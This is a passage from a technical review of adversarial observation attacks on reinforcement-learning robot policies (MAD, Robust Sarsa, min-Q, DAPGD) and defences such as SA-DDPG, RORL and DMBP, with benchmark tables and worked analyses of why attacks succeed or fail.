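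These are also results for one trained policy per robot, and other policies for the same robot can respond quite differently. Zhang and colleagues attacked policies trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which draw their actions from a Gaussian distribution. At the same budget of 0.075, MAD cut the PPO hopper's return from 3,168 to 1,505. It cut the return of Humanoid, a human-shaped robot with 376 readings, from 5,271 to 1,140, while random errors did no damage. But the PPO walker scored 4,469 under MAD, compared with 4,620 without an attack, so it would have seemed robust to anyone who tested it with MAD alone. Robust Sarsa reduced its return to 914.

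The robots are harder to compare because their error budgets differ. Reacher's readings could be off by up to one and a half times their usual variation, which is 30 times the walker's budget in relative terms. Random errors alone doubled Reacher's penalty, which isn't surprising when the errors can be larger than the usual variation.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the two attacks by minimising a weighted sum of the critic's estimate and the negative of the MAD objective. The combination was the strongest attack on Ant, Reacher and Walker2D, where it left returns of 142, −27.87 and 790. On Hopper it left a return of 2,056, compared with 606 under Robust Sarsa alone, so adding the action difference to a good critic can also weaken an attack.

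### Why the pendulum may have stayed up

The pendulum kept its perfect score in all 50 episodes under MAD, although Robust Sarsa brought the pole down every time. MAD's objective may explain this difference, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

The pendulum has one motor, so its action is a single number, and MAD maximises the square of the change in that number, regardless of the change's direction. Suppose the pole leans right and the policy pushes the cart right with a force of 0.2 to get back under it. One error raises the force to 0.5 and another lowers it to −0.1. Both change the action by 0.3, so they score the same under MAD. But the lower force lets the pole fall further, while the higher one brings it back, perhaps too fast.

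If the policy is nearly linear within the ball, the noise in the first step of the search determines which way the force changes. The direction would then vary at random from one time step to the next, and the pushes would largely cancel. Over 25 time steps, equal-sized changes in random directions typically add up to about five times a single change, whereas changes in the same direction add up to 25 times. The policy can also correct some of the remaining drift, because its readings are still roughly right. Robust Sarsa's critic indicates which direction is worse. Under that attack the pole fell after about 92 steps in nearly every episode, as we would expect from a consistent push the wrong way.

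Two facts complicate this explanation. The attack with the critic from training and the Sarsa attack without the penalty also account for direction, yet both left the pendulum's return at 1,000. A critic therefore helps only if its estimates are good enough to identify the harmful direction. The published results also include returns but not action differences, so the MAD search may have failed to find a large change in force.

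A robot with more motors can have its action changed in more directions, and the largest change is not necessarily in a harmful direction. An ant will probably stumble if all eight of its torques change drastically, whether each one increases or decreases. Hopper has only three motors, and some large changes to its action may do little harm or even help.

### An upper bound on the loss of return

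Zhang and colleagues based MAD on a theorem about the worst possible adversary. Let V(s) be the value of a state, meaning the expected discounted return from it, and let Ṽ(s) be its value when that adversary is present. Then

largest V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α × largest D(π(·|s), π(·|s′))

where D is the total variation distance between the action distributions for the true and the perturbed observation. The maximum on the right covers every state and every perturbation in its ball. The constant is

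α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R

where R is the largest absolute reward in a single step.

The proof uses the fact that a policy with a fixed adversary is equivalent to an ordinary policy that takes the action π(s′) in state s. An existing theorem limits how far the values of two policies can differ. Different actions may earn a lower reward immediately, which accounts for the 1 in the brackets, and may lead the robot into worse states, which accounts for the fraction.

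With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, the fraction is 0.99/0.0001 = 9,900, and α is 19,802 times the largest reward. Almost all of this comes from the effect on later states. The bound has to allow for an adversary that causes the worst deviation in every state, with every deviation leading to the worst possible future.

The constant is so large that the bound is uninformative in most cases. If each reward lies between −R and R, a value lies between −100R and 100R, so no adversary can reduce it by more than 200R. The theorem gives a tighter limit only if the total variation distance is below 200/19,802, or about 0.01.

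For a deterministic policy without added noise, the distance is 1 as soon as the action changes. The theorem then allows a loss of 19,802R, about a hundred times more than is possible. With Gaussian noise of spread σ on each action, Zhang and colleagues give the distance for a small action difference d as

√(2/π) × d/σ ≈ 0.80 d/σ

This formula uses a definition of total variation that is twice the usual one. The proof of the main theorem uses the usual definition, which gives a distance of about 0.40 d/σ. Combining the two formulas makes the bound twice as loose as necessary, but still valid.

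Even with the tighter figure, the theorem is informative only if the action difference is less than about a fortieth of σ. If σ is 0.1, no perturbation may change the action by more than 0.0025. More noise relaxes this requirement but makes the robot shake. The paper's best certificate, for a defended hopper, limits the action difference to 0.050 on average. For the theorem to be informative at that level, σ would have to be about 2, which is the full width of the torque range.

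The theorem is still a reason to train smooth policies, but it doesn't justify using an attack's result to measure lost return. The largest action difference over all states is an upper limit on the search result, and a constant times that difference is an upper limit on the loss. These limits don't show how the search result and the loss are related. A search may find a huge change in an action that hardly affects the return, or it may miss the change that makes the robot fall.

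### Three states and a lying sensor

The three-state toy world shows how an adversary can cut the best policy's value from 100 to 0 even though no neural network is involved. The states form a circle, and in each of them the agent can stay or move on to the next. Moving out of state 1 earns one point, as does staying in state 2 or state 3. Everything else earns nothing. (The printed list of transitions is slightly different, but the published values fit these rules.)

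The best ordinary policy leaves state 1 and then stays in state 2 forever. It earns one point at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

The adversary reports state 1 as state 2, and states 2 and 3 as state 1. In state 1, the agent acts as if it were in state 2 and stays where it is, earning no reward. In state 2, it acts as if it were in state 1 and moves to state 3, again for no reward. The same error then takes it from state 3 to state 1, where it remains. Its value is 0 from every starting state.

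Zhang and colleagues calculated the values of all eight deterministic policies. The six that use both actions have a value of zero, because the adversary can always make them choose the wrong action. The table gives the values of the other two and of a policy that chooses by coin toss, all with the adversary present.

| Policy | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 | Start in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
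| Best ordinary policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

No deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin toss from every state, although with a truthful sensor some deterministic policy always matches or beats any random one. No single policy is best from every state either. A policy worth 100 from both states 2 and 3 must always stay when it observes either of them. To earn anything from state 1, it would sometimes have to move when it observes state 1, and the adversary could then make it move from states 2 and 3 by reporting them as state 1.

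"Always stay" has an action difference of zero for every false observation, so no action-difference attack could find a fault in it. Yet it earns no reward from state 1 even when the sensor is accurate. The adversary reduces the best ordinary policy's reward by 100, while the theorem allows a loss of up to 19,802.

### Training a policy to keep its action steady

The defence, *state-adversarial DDPG* (SA-DDPG), uses the attack's objective as a penalty. Besides raising the critic's estimate, each update of the actor also tries to reduce

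κ × Σ max ‖π(s′) − π(s)‖

where the sum runs over a batch of recorded states, the maximum over the perturbation ball of each state, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. A high κ makes the policy steadier but may stop it from reacting when it should. Zhang and colleagues tried four values between 0.1 and 3 for the pendulum and Reacher, and four between 30 and 1,000 for the other robots.

Training begins with a million ordinary steps so that the robot first learns its task. The budget then rises from zero to its final value over half a million steps and stays there for another half million.

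Every update requires an estimate of the largest action difference, which they obtained either with the noisy gradient search from the MAD attack or with *convex relaxation*. The search may miss the worst perturbation, and training then doesn't correct for it. Convex relaxation replaces each non-linear unit in the network with a simpler region that encloses its graph. This yields an upper bound on the action difference, so reducing the bound is guaranteed to limit the true maximum. The relaxation they chose takes a few times as much computation as running the network.

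The next table gives the mean returns of the defended policies. "Critic" is the attack that uses the critic from training, and "combined" is the weighted mixture of Robust Sarsa and MAD.

| Robot | Defence | No attack | Random | Critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Gradient | 2,186 | 2,162 | 2,076 | 2,128 | 2,038 | 2,007 |
| Ant | Relaxation | 2,254 | 2,249 | 1,826 | 2,106 | 1,820 | 2,005 |
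| Hopper | Gradient | 3,068 | 3,071 | 2,899 | 3,093 | 1,729 | 1,609 |
| Hopper | Relaxation | 3,128 | 3,036 | 2,546 | 2,959 | 1,258 | 1,202 |
| InvertedPendulum | Gradient | 1,000 | 1,000 | 423 | 733 | 832 | 724 |
| InvertedPendulum | Relaxation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reacher | Gradient | −5.38 | −11.41 | −12.10 | −11.94 | −11.69 | −12.01 |
| Reacher | Relaxation | −5.24 | −9.87 | −11.51 | −12.43 | −11.40 | −12.44 |
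| Walker2D | Gradient | 3,318 | 3,058 | 1,210 | 3,252 | 2,224 | 1,933 |
| Walker2D | Relaxation | 4,540 | 4,216 | 2,245 | 4,135 | 1,986 | 2,315 |

Every robot's worst result improved, in most cases greatly. Ant's lowest return rose from 142 to 2,007 with the gradient version, and with relaxation the pendulum kept its perfect score under all five attacks. Ant and Walker2D also did better when not attacked. The penalty may have made their training more stable, although the undefended versions were weak and had plenty of room to improve.

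Testing this defence with MAD alone would have missed most of the remaining weakness, because the training reduces the action difference that MAD maximizes. On Ant, Hopper and Walker2D, MAD never reduced a defended policy's return by more than 9%. Robust Sarsa still removed 60% of the return of the hopper trained with relaxation and 56% of the walker's. The walker lost a smaller share, 49%, without any defence, but its remaining return was twice as high with the defence.

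The gradient version made the pendulum more vulnerable to some attacks. The undefended pendulum had a perfect score under MAD and the critic from training, but the defended one scored 733 and 423. Reacher also handled random errors slightly worse after training with the penalty. With an error limit of 1.5 standard deviations, a steady policy may have to ignore information it needs to reach the target.

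The older defence, proposed by Pattanaik and colleagues, was to train the policy while attacking it. In this comparison, it worsened results on several robots. With attacks in half of the training steps, the pendulum's return under MAD fell from 1,000 to 238 and Hopper's return under Robust Sarsa fell from 606 to 41. Training with an attack at every step left Hopper performing poorly even without an adversary, with a return of only 973.

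### The same attacks on stronger policies

In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) remark that DDPG doesn't seem to perform adequately on Ant, Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner with 17 readings). They repeated the attacks on policies trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a newer method that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. They report means over 20 episodes, with and without the smoothness penalty from 2020.

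| Robot (budget) | Penalty | No attack | Random | MAD | Critic | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | No | 10,985 | 6,411 | 3,288 | 3,424 | 4,215 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | Yes | 6,350 | 6,127 | 5,837 | 2,601 | 3,183 |
| Hopper (0.075) | No | 3,199 | 3,213 | 3,194 | 3,281 | 3,337 |
| Hopper (0.075) | Yes | 3,237 | 3,234 | 3,237 | 2,947 | 3,290 |
| Walker2D (0.05) | No | 5,866 | 5,601 | 4,288 | 3,550 | 2,732 |
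| Walker2D (0.05) | Yes | 5,840 | 5,824 | 5,784 | 5,180 | 5,766 |
| Ant (0.15) | No | 6,583 | 996 | −27 | −23 | −106 |
| Ant (0.15) | Yes | 6,790 | 6,117 | 4,847 | 1,687 | 937 |

The SAC ant's return was more than four times that of the 2020 DDPG ant, but the SAC ant was far more fragile. Random errors alone cut its return by 85%, at a smaller nominal budget than the one at which the DDPG ant had lost 1%. The SAC hopper was almost unaffected by every attack in the table. How well a robot resisted attack in 2020 therefore depended partly on the policy controlling it.

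The drawback of the smoothness penalty is clearest on HalfCheetah, where it reduced the return without an attack by 42%. The penalty raised the return under MAD from 3,288 to 5,837, but under the critic-based attack the smoother policy scored 2,601, compared with 3,424 for the original. On Walker2D, the penalty barely reduced the return without an attack and helped against every attack.

Nakanishi and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness of the 2020 defences to the lack of an adversary that could estimate long-term reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had already trained such adversaries in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). These adversaries made robots run backwards where Robust Sarsa had only stopped them. MAD has stayed in use nevertheless, and *CIVA* included a version of it in 2026.

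## Fifty samples against policies trained from recorded data

The 2020 robots learned by trial and error in a simulator. In *offline reinforcement learning*, a policy learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience, which suits tasks where trials would be expensive or dangerous, as in robotics or health care. In 2022, Yang and colleagues attacked such policies and trained others to resist, using a method called RORL (robust offline reinforcement learning). Their basic action-difference attack sampled 50 random errors at each step and kept the one that changed the action most. They also ran a gradient version against the same policies, so their results show how much damage the sampled search missed.

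### How recorded data can leave a policy erratic

In offline training, the critic can overrate actions that the data don't contain. Its training target includes its own estimate of the value of the action that the policy would take in the next state. If the data don't contain that action, no recorded reward can correct the estimate. The policy moves towards whichever action has the highest estimate, so it tends to pick actions that the critic overrates. A robot learning by trial and error would try such an action, and falling over would lower the estimate. Offline methods instead keep the policy close to the recorded actions or lower the critic's estimates for unfamiliar ones.

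These precautions mostly concern unfamiliar actions. Training fits the policy and the critic at the recorded observations but does little to control how they behave at nearby ones. Yang and colleagues argue that the critic's estimates can change drastically between neighbouring observations and that the policy then becomes unstable. An adversary can easily produce unfamiliar observations. A walker's height, joint angles and speeds vary together as it moves, so raising some readings and lowering others will often give a combination that never occurred in a recorded walk.

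The researchers illustrated the problem with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a popular offline method that lowers the critic's estimates for unrecorded actions. They trained a CQL policy on Walker2D data and used gradient steps to find the observation errors that changed its action most. As the maximum error size rose from 0.05 to 0.14, the critic's estimates for the perturbed observations moved further from those for the recorded ones. Penalizing this variation made the estimates steadier, and the walker kept more of its return under attack.

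A policy's robustness to noise also seems to depend on the recorded data it was trained on. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Policy*, trained deterministic policies with TD3+BC, an offline method that penalises departures from the recorded actions. They used D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data, on whose scale random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. On HalfCheetah, Gaussian noise with a spread of 0.05 lowered the score only from 43.2 to 42.6 for policies trained on varied data recorded while another policy was learning, but from 102.7 to 62.4 for policies trained on a single expert's data.

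An expert rarely stumbles, so its data contain few examples of how to recover. But the expert-trained policies also scored more than twice as high without noise, and a faster gait may be easier to disrupt. The noise barely affected Hopper policies trained on expert data (112.3 and 111.8), so narrow data don't always make a policy fragile.

The harm from an observation error also depends on how well the robot copes with the wrong action. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) tested this separately by altering the actions of simulated legged robots but not their observations. Policies trained offline, whether deterministic or stochastic, were more vulnerable to adversarial changes than policies trained by trial and error. The return of one hopper trained offline fell from 879 to 790 with random changes to its actions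 and to 432 with adversarial ones.

### Fifty draws or twenty gradient searches

Yang and colleagues attacked policies for HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Hopper trained on the "medium" D4RL data, which were collected by a single policy of middling skill. They compared RORL with two other offline methods, EDAC and SAC-10. In these tests, all three used an *ensemble* of ten critics trained on the same data. The critics' estimates tend to differ where data are scarce, and the policy learns from the lowest of the ten. EDAC also trains the critics to differ from one another.

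The budgets ran from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. With the standard deviations given earlier for recorded walks, a budget of 0.3 allows an error of 37 millimetres in the walker's height and 2 degrees in its thigh angle. A budget of 0.3 is six times the walker's budget in the 2020 experiments.

The gradient version, which Yang and colleagues call "mixed-order", starts from 20 random points in the ball, takes ten steps of ε/10 from each, and keeps the best result. On the linear policy with 17 equal weights, sign steps of this size would find roughly 90% of the largest possible action change, compared with 35% for the sampled search's 50 draws. The gradient version also takes more computation, with 200 gradient steps instead of 50 runs of the policy.

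The table gives D4RL scores averaged over all the budgets and over four training runs. "Min-Q" is an attack that uses the critic.

| Robot | Policy | Random | Action difference, 50 draws | Action difference, gradient | Min-Q, 50 draws | Min-Q, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | RORL | 58.6 | 49.5 | 38.0 | 43.5 | 28.2 |
| HalfCheetah | EDAC | 59.2 | 44.5 | 33.0 | 38.1 | 25.0 |
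| HalfCheetah | SAC-10 | 60.1 | 45.6 | 34.2 | 39.8 | 25.7 |
| Walker2D | RORL | 94.1 | 91.0 | 56.9 | 71.0 | 43.3 |
| Walker2D | EDAC | 95.1 | 68.3 | 37.2 | 62.1 | 35.9 |
| Walker2D | SAC-10 | 48.2 | 37.0 | 23.0 | 29.2 | 18.5 |
| Hopper | RORL | 84.8 | 78.4 | 53.9 | 51.5 | 34.7 |
| Hopper | EDAC | 72.2 | 69.7 | 45.5 | 38.3 | 23.7 |
| Hopper | SAC-10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The gradient search did much more damage than the 50 draws to every policy that had learned its task. SAC-10 never learned to hop, so its Hopper scores don't measure its robustness. The difference was greatest for RORL on Walker2D. That policy averaged 94 under random errors and 91 under the 50-draw attack, so testing it with 50 draws alone would have made it look almost immune. The gradient search lowered its average to 57.

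Yang and colleagues conclude that single random errors are ineffective against ensemble-based policies. This is clearly true on Walker2D, where EDAC's average score under random errors is 95.1 whether or not larger budgets are given more weight, so even the largest errors had almost no effect. On HalfCheetah, the weighted average is only two points lower than the plain one.

But EDAC's hopper was less robust. Under random errors, its plain average is 72.2 and its weighted average is 61.7. If the score fell linearly as the budget grew, these averages would imply a score of about 104 with no errors and 41 at a budget of 0.3. The first is close to the 103.6 that Yang and colleagues measured for EDAC without an attack. Large random errors therefore seem to have reduced this hopper's score by more than half, and choosing the best of 50 samples lowered its average by only another 2.5 points.

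Zhang and colleagues proved an upper bound on the loss of performance that depends on the true maximum difference between action distributions. Yang and colleagues describe the action-difference attack as a proved upper bound on this loss, but a search may not find that maximum.

### Attacks that use the critic

The min-Q attack, the critic-based attack described earlier, minimises Q(s, π(s′)), the estimated return of the misled action. Q is the average of the ten critics' estimates. Yang and colleagues ran the attack with both searches, so the effect of the objective can be separated from that of the search.

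When both attacks used the same search, min-Q did more damage than the action-difference attack to every policy that had learned its task. But on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, a better search mattered more than access to the critic. The action-difference attack with gradients did more damage to all three policies than min-Q with 50 draws. On Hopper, min-Q did more damage even with the weaker search, perhaps because the one-legged robot tips over more easily in some directions than in others.

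Once the attacker used gradients, access to EDAC's critics hardly helped against EDAC's walker, which averaged 35.9 under the min-Q attack and 37.2 under the action-difference attack. The quality of the critics may be the reason. Yang and colleagues repeated the min-Q attacks with the critics swapped, using RORL's to attack EDAC and EDAC's to attack RORL. At the largest budget, RORL's walker scored 37.3 points more than EDAC's when the attacker used each policy's own critics, and 51.2 points more when the attacker used the same critics against both. They suggest that EDAC's critics aren't smooth and guide the attacker poorly. If so, EDAC's own critics made it look more robust than it was, and RORL's smoother critics were a better guide.

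Nguyen and colleagues made a similar comparison on deterministic policies, searching with five gradient steps and a budget of 0.05. They tried both the critic from training and a "robust critic" that the attacker trains on 10,000 steps of the finished policy's behaviour, much as in Robust Sarsa. The next table gives the mean D4RL scores of TD3+BC policies trained on expert data.

| Robot | No attack | Random | Action difference | Critic from training | Robust critic |
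|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 102.7 | 62.4 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 26.2 |
| Hopper | 112.3 | 111.8 | 98.1 | 79.3 | 102.4 |
| Walker2D | 104.7 | 105.4 | 100.3 | 67.3 | 88.6 |

On Walker2D, the action-difference attack removed 4% of the score, while the attack using the critic from training removed 36%. On HalfCheetah, the action-difference attack was stronger. This may be partly because HalfCheetah's episodes don't end when it falls, so an attacker has to disrupt the gait throughout the episode instead of causing one well-timed mistake. Large changes in action do this well whatever their direction. The same pattern held for policies trained on a mix of expert and medium behaviour, but not for those trained on the varied data from a learning period, where the critic attack left HalfCheetah with 29.2 points and the action-difference attack left it with 37.6.

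On Hopper and Walker2D with expert data, the robust critic was weaker than the critic from training. Ten thousand steps may be too few to learn which actions make an expert robot fall, since it seldom falls.

### Smoothness near the data, pessimism beyond it

RORL adds three terms to the usual training of an ensemble. Each uses perturbed observations drawn at random from a ball around a recorded observation, with 20 draws per recorded observation in the tests above.

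The *policy smoothing* term penalises the largest change in the policy's action distribution among the draws. Training therefore runs the same sampled search as the attack and adjusts the policy to reduce the largest change it finds.

*Critic smoothing* does the same for the estimated return. If the estimate for the recorded action changes by δ when the observation changes, the penalty is

0.8 δ² if δ is positive, and 0.2 δ² if δ is negative

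An error that makes the situation look better is therefore penalized four times as heavily as one that makes it look equally worse. Overestimates are the greater danger in offline training, because the policy learns to choose actions whose values are overestimated.

Smoothing has a drawback near the edge of the data, where a good recorded state may lie close to a dangerous one that nobody recorded. Forcing the critic to give both similar estimates makes the dangerous state look safe. RORL counters this with a *pessimism* term for perturbed observations and the actions that the policy would choose there. It moves each critic's estimate towards

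Q(s′, a′) − λu

where u is the standard deviation among the ten critics and λ sets the strength. If the critics' estimates have a standard deviation of 20 and λ is 1, each critic's target is 20 points below its current estimate. Where the critics agree, the term has almost no effect. For the walker in the attack tests, λ fell from 1 to 0.1 during training. HalfCheetah needed no pessimism term, because taking the lowest of ten estimates was already cautious enough.

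Yang and colleagues removed the terms one at a time on Walker2D and repeated the attacks. In the last row of the table, the pessimism term applied only to recorded observations, not perturbed ones.

| Version | Random | Action difference, 50 draws | Action difference, gradient | Min-Q, 50 draws | Min-Q, gradient | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RORL | 94.1 | 90.9 | 56.9 | 71.0 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
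| No pessimism | 68.4 | 62.0 | 37.6 | 35.9 | 22.0 | 45.2 |
| No policy smoothing | 92.8 | 78.7 | 48.6 | 67.1 | 39.3 | 65.3 |
| No critic smoothing | 92.7 | 91.1 | 57.3 | 62.2 | 40.2 | 68.7 |
| Pessimism at recorded observations only | 74.1 | 70.5 | 44.1 | 46.3 | 26.9 | 52.4 |

Pessimism mattered most and critic smoothing mattered least. However, the version without pessimism was probably a worse walker to begin with, since it scored only 68 under random errors, which had almost no effect on EDAC's walker. In a separate test without any attack, removing the pessimism term lowered RORL's performance on the same data almost to that of SAC-10.

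Policy smoothing did the most to narrow the gap between random errors and errors chosen to change the action, while pessimism mainly raised all the scores. Without smoothing, the walker scored 93 under random errors, but 79 when the error was chosen from 50 draws to change the action most. With all three terms, choosing the error this way lowered the score by only three points.

Removing critic smoothing made no real difference to scores under the action-difference attacks, but it lowered the score from 71 to 62 under min-Q with 50 draws. The smoothing term had a weight of only 0.0001 in training, so this result doesn't rule out a larger effect at a higher weight.

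Smoothing without pessimism gave mixed results. When Yang and colleagues added both smoothing terms to EDAC, its walker did slightly better at budgets of 0.2 to 0.3 but clearly worse overall. Adding the terms to implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method that doesn't need an ensemble, helped a little on Walker2D and Hopper and hardly at all on HalfCheetah.

RORL's training errors were much smaller than the largest errors in the tests. The policy smoothing term covered errors of up to 0.07 for the walker and 0.01 for the hopper, while the test attacks used errors of up to 0.3. The hopper's remaining robustness to large errors must therefore come from the other terms or from behaviour that policy smoothing did not directly control.

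RORL's resistance to the 50 draws does not seem to depend on having trained with the same kind of search. Yang and colleagues trained another version that used gradients to find the errors in about half of the training steps. Under attack, it did slightly better on HalfCheetah and slightly worse on Walker2D, and it took two and a half times as long to train. Weak searches thus seem less of a problem in training than in testing. Yang and colleagues think that three million training steps may have narrowed the gap between the two versions. A policy that meets fresh random errors in that many steps sees far more than 50 of them.

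### Which distance to maximise

RORL, EDAC and SAC-10 don't output a single action. For each observation they produce a Gaussian distribution, with a mean μ and a spread σ for every motor. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the action difference with the *Jeffreys divergence*, the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, which treats the two distributions symmetrically. If an error changes one motor's mean from μ to μ′ and its spread from σ to σ′, the divergence is

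¼ (σ′²/σ² + σ²/σ′² − 2) + ¼ (μ′ − μ)² (1/σ² + 1/σ′²)

The first part depends only on the spreads and the second mainly on the means. When the spreads are equal, the first part is zero and the second becomes

(μ′ − μ)² / (2σ²)

With several motors, the terms add up to half the weighted squared action difference that the MAD attack maximises. If all motors have the same spread, this weighted difference ranks observation errors in the same order as the ordinary action difference.

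When the spread depends on the observation, the two measures can give different results. An error that doubles a motor's spread without changing its mean has a divergence of 0.56, the same as an error that only moves the mean by 1.06 spreads. Researchers often have the robot act on the mean when they test a trained policy. Doubling the spread then has no effect on the robot's movements, so the attacker would have used part of the budget on a change that doesn't help the attack.

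The limits on torque can cause another mismatch between the divergence and the change in torque. Policies of this family usually pass the Gaussian value through the function tanh, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. Because tanh can be inverted, it doesn't alter the divergence. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5. Moving the mean from 3 to 5 gives a divergence of 8, and moving it from 0 to 0.5 gives 0.5. A search guided by the divergence would choose the first change, even though the motor is already near full power and the torque rises by only 0.005, compared with 0.46 for the second.

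For a deterministic policy, measuring the final torques avoids both mismatches. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) used this form of the attack in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*. They tried 50 random errors, as in RORL, but kept the one that most changed the action of a deterministic IQL policy, measured by squared distance. Their error budgets went up to 0.5.

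### Why a single sampled action is a poor target

An attacker of a stochastic policy could also sample one action for the true observation and one for the perturbed observation, and push the two actions apart. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, argue that attacks on single sampled actions have little effect on the policy's distribution. The policy can choose a neighbouring action that works nearly as well as the one under attack when actions are continuous. They also point out that a gradient based on one sample does not account for the policy's randomness.

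To see the effect of this randomness, suppose that the spread for one motor is 0.5 and the error so far has raised the mean by 0.1. A draw from the shifted distribution minus a draw from the original then has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so it is negative 44% of the time. When it is negative, the gradient step moves the mean back towards its original value, and the search makes little progress.

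Duan and colleagues' attack, called DAPGD, compares the whole distributions instead. It uses the *Bhattacharyya distance*,

−ln ∫ √(p(a) q(a)) da

where p and q are the action distributions for the true and the perturbed observation. The integral measures their overlap. It is 1 for identical distributions, which gives a distance of zero, and it falls towards zero as they separate.

The DAPGD experiments used a simulated racing car with two controls, speed and steering, in three navigation tasks. The policies were trained with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an online method, and sampled their actions from a distribution. With a budget of 0.1 and 100 gradient steps, the attack on sampled actions lowered the mean reward in the Circle task from 42.1 to 40.9, while DAPGD lowered it to 33.5. In Goal, the reward fell from 26.0 to 23.0 under the attack on sampled actions and to 20.0 under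 DAPGD. In Button, it fell from 9.1 to 7.0 and 5.4, in the same order.

These results support the argument against single draws, but they support the Bhattacharyya distance in particular less strongly. TPGD came closest to DAPGD in all three tasks, and its original form, designed for image classifiers, also compares distributions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. DAPGD removed 19% more reward than TPGD on average, but most of that lead came from Button, where it removed 45% more, compared with 6.5% in Goal and 4.8% in Circle.

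Duan and colleagues also tried several distances within their own attack on Button, and the Bhattacharyya distance did best. For Gaussians with equal spreads, however, it is

(μ′ − μ)² / (8σ²)

which is a quarter of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A search that uses only the sign of the gradient takes the same steps with either. Any real advantage must therefore come from spreads that change with the observation, and the rest would be chance.

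The objection to sampled actions doesn't apply to deterministic policies, which always choose the same action for the same observation. Sampling therefore adds no noise to the gradient, and the action difference compares everything the policy outputs. The Bhattacharyya distance and total variation can't measure how far apart two single actions are. Adding the same Gaussian noise to both actions makes the Bhattacharyya distance proportional to the squared action difference, so the attacker might as well maximise the action difference directly.

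## Defences that clean or coarsen the observation

SA-DDPG and RORL make a policy harder to attack by changing how it learns, but a defender can also process the observation before it reaches the policy. *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) trains a model to estimate the true readings from the recent past. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) rounds each reading to one of a few allowed values. Both methods raised scores under action-difference attacks, but such scores are hard to interpret without knowing whether the attacker's search included the extra processing.

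### Searching with or without the defence

Let D be the function that turns the received observation into the one the policy sees. The robot's action is then π(D(s′)), and an attacker who takes the defence into account maximises

‖π(D(s′)) − π(D(s))‖

An attack that takes the defence into account is called an *adaptive attack*. An attacker who ignores the defence searches for the s′ that maximises ‖π(s′) − π(s)‖ on the undefended policy and sends the s′ it finds, which the defence then alters.

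Searching on the bare policy and searching through the defence can give very different results. Suppose a policy responds strongly to the torso's height and weakly to its forward speed, and the defence restores the height exactly but doesn't correct the speed. A search on the bare policy would mainly alter the height reading, and the defence would undo that change. The defended policy would look robust, but a search through the defence could do more harm by concentrating on speed.

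Sampled search is easy to make adaptive, because the attacker only has to pass each candidate through the defence D before running the policy. Gradient search also needs the derivative of D, which takes a lot of compute for a diffusion model and is zero almost everywhere for rounding.

### Estimating the true readings from recent history

DMBP (diffusion model-based predictor) adds a memory of earlier readings, which an ordinary policy lacks. A *diffusion model* is a neural network that learns to remove noise from data in small steps, and is best known for generating images.

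In training, DMBP takes a recorded state s and adds Gaussian noise at a random level i between 1 and 10:

sⁱ = √ᾱᵢ s + √(1 − ᾱᵢ) ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, and ᾱᵢ starts just below 1 and falls as the level rises. The network receives the noisy state, the level, the previous action and the four preceding states, and learns to predict ε. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of s. Yang and Xu keep the noise small because a sensor reading is already roughly right, whereas an image generator starts from pure noise. With their published settings, the spread of the noise at level 10 is about 0.16.

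On the robot, DMBP does the following at each time step:

1. Treat the received observation as a state with noise at a chosen level.
2. Predict the noise from the observation, the previous action and the earlier estimates, and remove part of it.
3. Repeat at each lower level, adding a little fresh noise every time except the last.
4. Run this whole chain 50 times in parallel and average the results.
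5. Give the average to the policy, and store it for the next time step.

Because DMBP relies on its own earlier estimates, one bad estimate can make the next one worse. Ordinary diffusion training wouldn't prepare the network for this, since it always supplies the true earlier states. Yang and Xu therefore train on short runs of two to six consecutive states, in which the network works from its own estimates after the first step. On Hopper, a model trained without these runs drifted from the true trajectory. The method assumes that the first state of each episode is known exactly.

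DMBP works with any finished policy. It can also fill in readings that are missing altogether, using a longer chain of 100 levels.

### Twenty draws through the denoiser

Yang and Xu define the maximum action-difference attack with a general divergence between action distributions. In practice, they draw 20 perturbed observations from the box and keep the one whose output has the largest Euclidean distance from the original output. For a deterministic policy such as TD3+BC, that distance is the ordinary action difference.

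When they test the defended policy, they pass all 20 candidates through DMBP before comparing the actions, so the attack is adaptive. It even has an unfair advantage, because the attacker chooses among DMBP's finished estimates, whereas a real attacker would have to send an observation without knowing what random noise DMBP was about to add. Averaging over 50 chains should keep this advantage small.

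The budgets apply to raw readings. A budget of 0.10 lets the attack shift the walker's height reading by 10 centimetres, which is 81% of the standard deviation given earlier for recorded walks, but shift the foot's angular velocity by less than 2% of its standard deviation. The largest errors relative to normal variation therefore fall on slowly changing readings, where a record of the last few steps probably helps most. DMBP might do less well against the same attack with normalised budgets.

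The table gives D4RL scores for TD3+BC without and with DMBP. "Varied" data come from another policy's learning period.

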